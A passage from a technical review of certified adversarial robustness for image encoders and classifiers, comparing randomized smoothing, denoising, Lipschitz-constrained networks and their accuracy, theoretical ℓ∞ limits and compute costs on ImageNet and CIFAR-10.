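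The experiments are only indirect evidence about self-supervised encoders. Deng and colleagues took their frozen networks from ordinary classification models, and nothing in the paper indicates that these were trained with self-supervision. The method would work the same way on a self-supervised encoder if the client has access to its weights.

### Denoising in the embedding

In *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025) wanted the accuracy of a diffusion denoiser with less computation. Self-supervised training teaches the encoder of their model, rRCM, to give noisy and clean copies of an image similar embeddings, and the model never reconstructs a clean image.

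The program adds the same random noise pattern to an image at two neighbouring strengths, then pulls the two embeddings together and pushes them away from those of other images. Each step in strength is small, but together the steps connect the clean image to one that is almost pure noise. The encoder also receives the noise strength as an input. A second loss applies ordinary contrastive training to cropped and recoloured copies, so that the embeddings describe what is in the image.

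Lei and colleagues then fine-tuned the encoder and a linear layer with labels, separately for each noise level. They found it difficult to train a transformer from scratch with the same fine-tuning loss, but the pretrained one learned smoothly.

rRCM needs much less compute than diffusion methods. With 10,000 noisy copies on one A800 graphics card, it certified an ImageNet image in 6 seconds. The method of Carlini and colleagues took 3 minutes 52 seconds (39 times as long), DiffSmooth's fastest setting took 4 minutes 41 seconds (47 times), and DensePure's fastest setting took 17 minutes (171 times). The mean of these three ratios matches the 85-fold saving reported in the paper. With repeated denoising, DensePure took 52 minutes.

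rRCM saves little or no time over classifiers that never used a denoiser. With 100,000 copies, it took 53 seconds and ordinary smoothed classifiers took 80, which Lei and colleagues attribute to faster software. On CIFAR-10, rRCM took 16 seconds, diffusion took 52 and the small ordinary classifiers took 4. rRCM's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was good, at 83.6% for unaltered images, 61.4% at a radius of 0.5 and 39.2% at 1.0.

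Lei and colleagues also report higher certified accuracy than the diffusion methods. In their ImageNet table, a deeper version of rRCM reaches 64.0% at a radius of 0.5, compared with 61.0% for the method of Carlini and colleagues. They reran that method with a classifier the size of their standard model, which is a reasonable way to compare the two designs at similar sizes. However, Carlini and colleagues' original version, which used BEiT-Large, had reached 71.1%.

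### Comparing the designs on ImageNet

The next table collects the ImageNet results. Each entry uses the noise level that works best at that radius, so no single classifier achieves all the accuracies in a row. The figures for diffusion with BEiT-Large come from Wu and colleagues, and those for DiffSmooth come from Deng and colleagues, who don't report accuracies at radius 0.

| Design | What the designers trained with labels | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
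|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, ResNet50 | Everything, from scratch | 67% | 49% | 37% | 29% | 19% |
| Diffusion, then BEiT-Large | Nothing new; the classifier was ready-made | 82.8% | 71.1% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 29.5% |
| DiffSmooth, ViT-Large | The classifier, on noisy images | not given | 77.2% | 63.2% | 53.0% | 37.6% |
| DMAE, ViT-Base | Everything, after pretraining | 78.1% | 69.6% | 57.9% | 47.8% | 35.4% |
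| DMAE, ViT-Large | Everything, after pretraining | 81.7% | 73.6% | 64.6% | 53.7% | 41.5% |
| Adapter, ViT-Large | Adapter and linear layer | not given | 75.4% | 65.1% | 54.3% | 36.7% |
| rRCM, deeper version | Everything, after pretraining | 77.4% | 64.0% | 51.2% | 40.0% | 32.6% |

Of these designs, DiffSmooth leads at radius 0.5 and DMAE at 2.0. Between those radii, the adapter and DMAE are about half a point apart. That gap is too small to rank them, because most of these tests used only 500 or 1,000 images, and with 500 images chance alone typically shifts a result by about two points.

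DMAE's ViT-Base version beats the deeper rRCM at every radius and, like rRCM, makes a single pass through one network for each noisy copy. Lei and colleagues leave DMAE out of their ImageNet comparison, so their claim to the best results holds only among the methods they list.

The size of the classifier explains much of the variation. When Lei and colleagues reran DiffSmooth with a ViT-Base classifier, it certified 62.2% of images at a radius of 0.5, 15 points fewer than the ViT-Large version in the table. Deng and colleagues list a self-supervised ViT-Large that was simply fine-tuned on noisy images, without a denoiser, adapter or special pretraining. It certified 70.2% at 0.5, compared with 49% for the ResNet50 of Cohen and colleagues. A large pretrained encoder and ordinary fine-tuning on noisy images therefore produce most of the improvement at small radii. The more specialized methods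 have a clearer advantage at 2.0, where the same ViT-Large certified 32.0%.

### When the classes are only captions

CLIP can classify images without labelled examples by comparing each image with one caption per class. Smoothing this classifier works as usual, because the majority vote uses only the predicted labels. But changing even one caption creates a new classifier, and its certificates must be computed from scratch.

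*Fast Certification of Vision-Language Models Using Incremental Randomized Smoothing* (Nirala et al., 2024) treats a classifier with new captions as a slightly changed version of one already certified. Suppose the old classifier gives the winning label to at least 95% of an image's noisy copies, and the new one disagrees with it on at most 2%. The new classifier must then give that label to at least 93%, so at σ = 0.25 its certified radius is at least 0.37, compared with 0.41 for the old one. Sampling can measure a small rate of disagreement more precisely than a rate near one half, so the second certificate needs fewer noisy copies. The method also stores intermediate results to avoid running the image encoder again.

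This reduces the computation needed for new certificates but doesn't make CLIP better at recognizing noisy images. *PromptSmooth* (Hussein et al., 2024) addresses that problem for medical image-text models by keeping the pretrained weights unchanged and learning text prompts that work better with the embeddings of noisy images. Neither method bounds how far the image embedding can move.

### RUSH and the difference between attacks and proofs

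*RUSH* (Pang, Liu and Zhou, 2022) combined contrastive training with randomized smoothing and reported a robust accuracy of 77.8% on CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255, more than 15 points above earlier work. This is the share of images that the classifier still labelled correctly after a particular attack. Although the paper introduces smoothing as a certified defence, the number is not a certified accuracy, and the paper contains no certified radius.

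RUSH trains a ResNet-18 with SimCLR and adds noise to one of the two altered copies of each image, shifting every colour value by an amount drawn uniformly between −0.3 and 0.3. Pang and colleagues then freeze the encoder, except for the bias terms of its normalization layers, and train a linear layer on noisy labelled images. At test time, the classifier takes a vote over 64 noisy copies of each image. Accuracy on unaltered images is 87.9%.

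The vote could support a certificate, but it would not cover the attack in the headline. If a share p of all possible noisy copies gets the winning label, the vote's result cannot change as long as the absolute changes to the colour values add up to less than 0.6 × (p − ½). This limit is largest when every copy gets the same label, and even then it is only 0.3. An attacker who changes all 3,072 values by 8/255 changes them by a total of about 96.

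Such a proof is far out of reach because the noisy copies of the original image barely overlap with those of the attacked image. The two noise ranges overlap by 94.77% along each colour value, but across all 3,072 values the shared part is 0.9477³⁰⁷², or about 10⁻⁷². The vote on the original image therefore puts almost no constraint on the vote on the attacked one. RUSH might still resist the attack, but only because of how its network behaves, and establishing that would take a different kind of proof.

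Randomness makes attacks on such a model look weaker than they could be. The main attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeatedly estimates how each colour value affects the classifier's error and moves every value in the direction that increases it. For a smoothed classifier, the attack has to estimate these effects from noisy copies of the image. If the random variation in one copy's estimate for a colour value is ten times the true effect, a single copy gives the right direction only about 54% of the time, and an average of 64 copies gives it about 79% of the time. An attacker who used thousands of copies would move more values in the right direction at each step.

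Pang and colleagues do average over 64 copies when they attack the 64-copy vote, which is much better than ignoring the noise. Even so, several of their results suggest that the attack is weak:

- Accuracy under attack rose from 77.5% to 78.3% when they increased the number of steps from 20 to 80. They take this as a sign that the attack had already reached its full strength, but an attack that gets stuck would produce the same pattern.
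- AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks that is usually harder to resist than PGD, left accuracy higher, at 79.5%.
- Images that PGD had altered to fool a different network, an adversarially trained contrastive model called ACL, reduced RUSH's accuracy to 62.3%.

The ACL result is the most damaging. An attacker with full knowledge of RUSH can submit the images made for ACL, so RUSH's accuracy against the best attack is at most about 62% and may be far lower. The paper states that every method did worst against attacks designed for it, but its table contradicts this for RUSH.

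If a model's answers are random, an attacker can also submit the same altered image repeatedly until the model mislabels it. RUSH's fastest version uses a single noisy copy per query and kept 73.7% accuracy under attack. If such a model labels an altered image correctly on 90% of random draws, the chance that it does so on ten queries in a row is only about 35%. Accuracy on one draw therefore overstates protection against an attacker who can retry and needs to succeed only once.

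Pang and colleagues attribute their results to a "natural robustness" in contrastive training. They argue that this training indirectly lowers the encoder's Lipschitz constant by giving altered copies of an image similar embeddings. In their own test, however, an ordinary SimCLR encoder with a linear layer and no noise had an accuracy of 92.6% on clean images and 0.0% under attack.

RUSH's comparison with supervised training gives better support for contrastive encoders. Both encoders were pretrained without noise. Noise was then added while training the final layer, and each prediction was decided by a vote over 64 noisy copies of the image. The contrastive encoder reached 87.2% accuracy on unaltered images, while an encoder pretrained with CIFAR-10 labels reached only 65.4%, down from 87.6% without noise. Smoothing depends on accuracy under noise, so this is a practical advantage for anyone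 who wants a certificate on a nearly frozen encoder, although RUSH doesn't provide one.

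## Why does certification cost accuracy, and how much?

Certified systems usually classify fewer unaltered images correctly than undefended ones, and only some of their correct answers are certified to a useful radius. The radii below are ℓ2 distances, and the smoothed ImageNet systems all use noise of σ = 0.5. A dash marks a figure that is unavailable or doesn't apply.

| Study | Encoder | Dataset | What is certified | Accuracy without the defence | Clean accuracy with it | Certified at the smaller radius | Certified at the larger radius |
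|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | None; ResNet50 classifier trained with labels | ImageNet | Label | – | 57% | 46% at 0.5 | 37% at 1.0 |
| Wu and colleagues | DMAE ViT-Base, frozen | ImageNet | Label | – | 26.4% | 16.7% at 0.5 | 10.6% at 1.0 |
| Wu and colleagues | DMAE ViT-Base, fine-tuned | ImageNet | Label | – | 73.0% | 64.8% at 0.5 | 57.9% at 1.0 |
| Xia and colleagues | CLIP, frozen, with added module | 50 ImageNet classes | Label | 95.9% | 86.7% | 72.6% at 0.5 | 50% at 1.0 |
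| Xia and colleagues | CLIP, frozen, with added module | 50 ImageNet classes | Cosine of at least 0.5 | – | – | 37% at 0.5 | at most 9.2% at 0.66 |
| Liu and colleagues | CLIP, fine-tuned | STL10 | Label | 98.5% | 61.2% | – | – |
| Lei and colleagues | rRCM, fine-tuned | CIFAR-10 | Label | – | 83.6% | 61.4% at 0.5 | 39.2% at 1.0 |
| Ghazanfari and colleagues | LipSim, margin 0.2 | NIGHT | Choice between two pictures | 96.2% | 85.6% | 62.9% at 0.14 | 11.2% at 0.42 |

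The three full ImageNet rows can be compared because they use the same classes, noise level and radii. The frozen and fine-tuned versions of DMAE are the most closely matched. The ResNet50 is a much smaller network than ViT-Base, so its lower accuracy is weak evidence about self-supervision.

The other rows shouldn't be ranked against these. Xia and colleagues' classifier chooses among 50 classes instead of 1,000, and their radii don't account for sampling error. CIFAR-10 has only ten classes, and its images are smaller, so the same radius allows larger changes to each colour value. LipSim chooses between two pictures.

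Three rows show a loss of clean accuracy: 9 points for the frozen CLIP, 37 for the fine-tuned CLIP and 11 for LipSim. These losses are measured against different baselines. The STL10 baseline is a linear probe, while LipSim is compared with its teacher, which is a different network.

### Unfamiliar noise and lost detail

Smoothing lowers accuracy most when the encoder was trained only on clean photographs. The noise added to a large image almost always has nearly the same ℓ2 length, so practically no noisy copy lies close to the original. Cohen and colleagues conclude that the distributions of clean and noisy images hardly overlap.

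Fine-tuning on noisy, labelled images can recover much of this loss, as the two DMAE rows show, but no training can restore the image detail that the noise destroys.

This is why a larger σ doesn't always give a larger radius. Suppose the correct label wins 99% of the vote at σ = 0.25, which gives a radius of 0.58. Doubling σ would double the radius if the label's share stayed at 99%. If the share fell below 88%, the radius would be smaller than 0.58, and below 50% there would be no certificate and another label might win.

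For the ResNet50 classifiers, raising σ from 0.25 to 0.5 cost 10 points of clean accuracy, and doubling it again cost another 13.

The second step is necessary for a radius of 2.0, because 100,000 noisy copies aren't enough to certify a radius above 1.9 at σ = 0.5. The main results table of Cohen and colleagues lists a certified accuracy of 19% at radius 2.0 beside σ = 0.5 and a clean accuracy of 57%, but the 19% must belong to the σ = 1.0 classifier, whose clean accuracy was 44%.

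### Restricting the Lipschitz constant

Constraining a network to a small Lipschitz constant can lower its accuracy, even if the network never processes a noisy image. For example, when Zeng and colleagues made most of a ResNet18 orthogonal, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by about 14 points.

The restriction may not have to reduce accuracy this much. A classifier can certify two images of different classes at radius r only if they are at least 2r apart, and different photographs are usually much further apart than current radii require. Brau and colleagues cite a 2025 proof that residual networks with a Lipschitz constant of 1 can approximate any function with the same constant, provided its output is a single number. It is unknown whether this holds for vector outputs, such as embeddings. Some of the loss may therefore come from the difficulty of training these networks rather than from limits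 on what they can represent.

Training involves a trade-off much like the choice of σ. An ordinary loss rewards the right label but does little to encourage a wide margin, so the certificates may be valid but cover only a tiny radius. Brau and colleagues describe losses that subtract a fixed amount from the correct class's score, which pushes the network to widen the margin. Raising the temperature, a second setting that smooths the loss, improves certified accuracy at large radii but lowers clean accuracy.

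More training data also improves certified accuracy. According to Brau and colleagues, doubling the training set adds about 5% on CIFAR-10, and artificially generated images have added up to 8%. Self-supervised training could in principle use far more images because it needs no labels, but the reported gains are for classifiers.

### Bounds that are looser than the network

A loose bound doesn't change predictions, so it doesn't by itself reduce clean accuracy. It reduces certified accuracy by failing to certify images that are robust, as CROWN did in Wang and Liu's tests.

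Training a network to make its bounds tighter lowers its clean accuracy. Cohen and colleagues compared smoothing with a 2018 method by Wong and colleagues that trains networks this way. The 2018 method restricted its networks so heavily that many of their filters became exactly zero. Smoothing the same small architecture gave higher certified accuracy at all but the smallest radii, and smoothing a 110-layer network did so at every radius.

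Smoothing can also underestimate a network's robustness, because its certified radius must hold for every network with the measured vote share. A particular network may be safe well beyond that radius.

### Keeping the whole embedding still

A representation certificate covers all movement of the embedding, including movement that doesn't affect a particular classifier's output. Suppose an attack moves a 768-dimensional embedding by 0.4. The output of a two-class linear probe depends only on the embedding's position along one direction. If the embedding moves in a random direction, that position typically changes by 0.4/√768, or about 0.014, but the certificate must still allow for the full 0.4.

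Clean accuracy falls only if someone changes the encoder to improve the certificate. Petrov and Kwiatkowska's fine-tuning changed it in this way, and lowered accuracy more for MoCo v2 than for MoCo v3. The fine-tuning used no labels, so it couldn't distinguish movement of the embeddings that would harm a later task from movement that wouldn't.

### Why smoothing struggles with changes to every pixel

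If an attacker changes all d colour values of an image by ε, the ℓ2 size of the change is ε√d. A certified ℓ2 radius of R therefore guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only R/√d. For a 224 by 224 colour image, √d is 388, so an ℓ2 radius of 1.0 becomes an ℓ∞ radius of about two thirds of a grey level.

Cohen and colleagues suspected that other kinds of noise might suit other measures of change. Three papers from 2020 show that changing the noise can't help much when change is measured in ℓ∞.

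Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, consider noise drawn independently for each colour value from the same symmetric, continuous distribution. They also assume that the certificate uses only the vote shares of the top two labels. Their proof relies on a classifier that adds up all the colour values and compares the total with a threshold. Much of the noise cancels in the sum, which leaves a standard deviation of σ√d. An attacker who adds ε to every value shifts the sum by εd, so the attack outweighs the noise once ε is a modest multiple of σ/√d. With two classes and a winning share of p, the certified ℓ∞ radius can't exceed

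σ / √(2d(1 − p)).

At σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, this limit is 1.2 grey levels for a 224 by 224 image. Gaussian noise achieves 0.4, so the best noise of this kind could improve on it about threefold. At the same vote share, certifying a change of 8 grey levels, a common size in research on attacks, would require a σ of at least 1.7, which is a standard deviation 1.7 times the range from black to white.

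*Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) covers any noise distribution, including those where the noise in different pixels is correlated, as long as every image gets noise from the same distribution and the guarantee holds for every base classifier. Such noise must look nearly the same after any shift the attacker can make, because otherwise some classifier could detect the shift and change its vote. An attacker with an ℓ∞ limit of ε has at least d/2 possible shifts at right angles to one another, each with an ℓ2 length of at least ε√(d/2). The noise must be wide in all these directions, so its variance must grow in proportion to d for 99% of the image's d colour values.

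*Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan et al., 2020) proves that, for two-class decisions based only on vote shares, the ℓ∞ radius shrinks as 1/√d even when the noise depends on the image. The theorem assumes that, after smoothing, some classifier can still distinguish any two images at least a distance of 1 apart.

This assumption is quite demanding for ℓ∞, although the paper calls it very mild. Two photographs that differ only in one colour value, 0 in one and 1 in the other, are an ℓ∞ distance of 1 apart, but a useful image classifier doesn't need to distinguish them. Very heavy noise could hide that difference while preserving patterns spread across the image. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a useful photograph classifier with a large ℓ∞ radius.

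Whether the certified ℓ∞ radius shrinks as images get larger depends on how much noise the images can tolerate. Cohen and colleagues argue that larger images can tolerate more, because averaging nearby pixels removes some of it. For example, averaging each 4 by 4 block of a 224 by 224 image gives a 56 by 56 image whose noise has a quarter of the standard deviation. The ℓ∞ radius would stay the same as images grew if the standard deviation σ could increase in proportion to √d, where d is the number of input dimensions, without lowering the vote shares.

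Kumar and colleagues tested this idea on 500 CIFAR-10 images at widths of 8, 16 and 32 pixels. At σ = 0.12, the larger versions had high enough vote shares to offset the √d penalty. But the advantage largely disappeared when they compared CIFAR-10 with ImageNet at σ = 0.25. The typical ℓ2 radius was about the same for both, so the ℓ∞ radius fell almost as fast as 1/√d. Tasks that use high-resolution images usually need the extra detail, so not all the extra pixels are redundant.

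All three theorems are about labels, but Blum and colleagues' argument also applies to averaged embeddings. Consider an encoder that maps some images to a vector u of length one and all others to −u. If the share of an image's noisy copies that map to u changes by t, the average embedding moves by 2t. Suppose some noise distribution guarantees that no permitted change to an image moves the average embedding of any unit-length encoder by more than B. Then no permitted change can shift any two-way vote by more than B/2, which is the condition in Blum and colleagues' proof. A general ℓ∞ guarantee for averaged embeddings therefore also requires noise that grows with √d, whereas an ℓ2 guarantee does not.

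A method can avoid these limits by using more information than the vote shares. Yang and colleagues mention a 2019 algorithm that does so but takes 100 times as long. *Double sampling randomized smoothing* is a later attempt that also adds computation, according to *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023). *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) derives a radius that also uses the Lipschitz continuity of the base classifier. This radius would be difficult to apply to CLIP or DINOv2, because nobody has established a usefully small bound on the Lipschitz constant of such large transformers.

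### How many noisy copies does a certificate need?

Even if all n noisy copies of an image get the same label, the true vote share could still be slightly below 1. With 99.9% confidence, it is at least 0.001^(1/n). For 100,000 copies, this bound is 0.99993, and Φ⁻¹(0.99993) is about 3.81, so the certified radius is limited to about 3.8σ. Increasing the radius further requires many more copies.

| Radius to certify | Copies needed if all agree |
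|---|---|
| σ | 40 |
| 2σ | 301 |
| 3σ | 5,114 |
| 4σ | about 218,000 |
| 5σ | about 24 million |

Most images are far from this limit and gain much less from extra copies. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* approximates the expected radius for a given number of copies by treating the error in the vote share as normally distributed. By that approximation, an image with a true share of 90% at σ = 0.5 gets a radius of about 0.56 from 1,000 copies and 0.63 from 100,000. A developer could therefore use 1,000 copies for most images and 100,000 only for those that need a large radius.

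The compute required depends mainly on how many noisy copies of an image the network processes, because each copy needs its own forward pass.

| Method | Passes to certify an image | Passes for an ordinary query |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote over labels | 100,100 | 100 or more |
| Center smoothing | 1,020,000 | thousands |
| Feature-Space Smoothing | 10,000, with no allowance for sampling error | 8 |
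| Lipschitz network | 1 | 1 |

*RRISE* (2026) estimates that certifying 50,000 ImageNet images by majority vote takes more than 1,500 GPU-hours. It proposes a surrogate model that predicts a new image's certified radius without the many forward passes needed for the vote. A predicted radius would be a certificate only if the surrogate's error had a proven bound.

Predicting an image's class takes fewer noisy copies than certifying the prediction, but using too few lowers accuracy. With 100 copies, the σ = 0.25 ImageNet classifier of Cohen and colleagues took 0.15 seconds per image and classified 65% of images correctly. It abstained on 12% because the vote was too close to pick a class at the chosen error rate. The abstention rate fell to 4% with 1,000 copies and 1% with 10,000.

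Even within the certified radius, an attacker can make the program abstain on most queries by altering the image until the top two labels are nearly tied. The certificate guarantees that the same label would win an exact vote, but it doesn't guarantee by how much.
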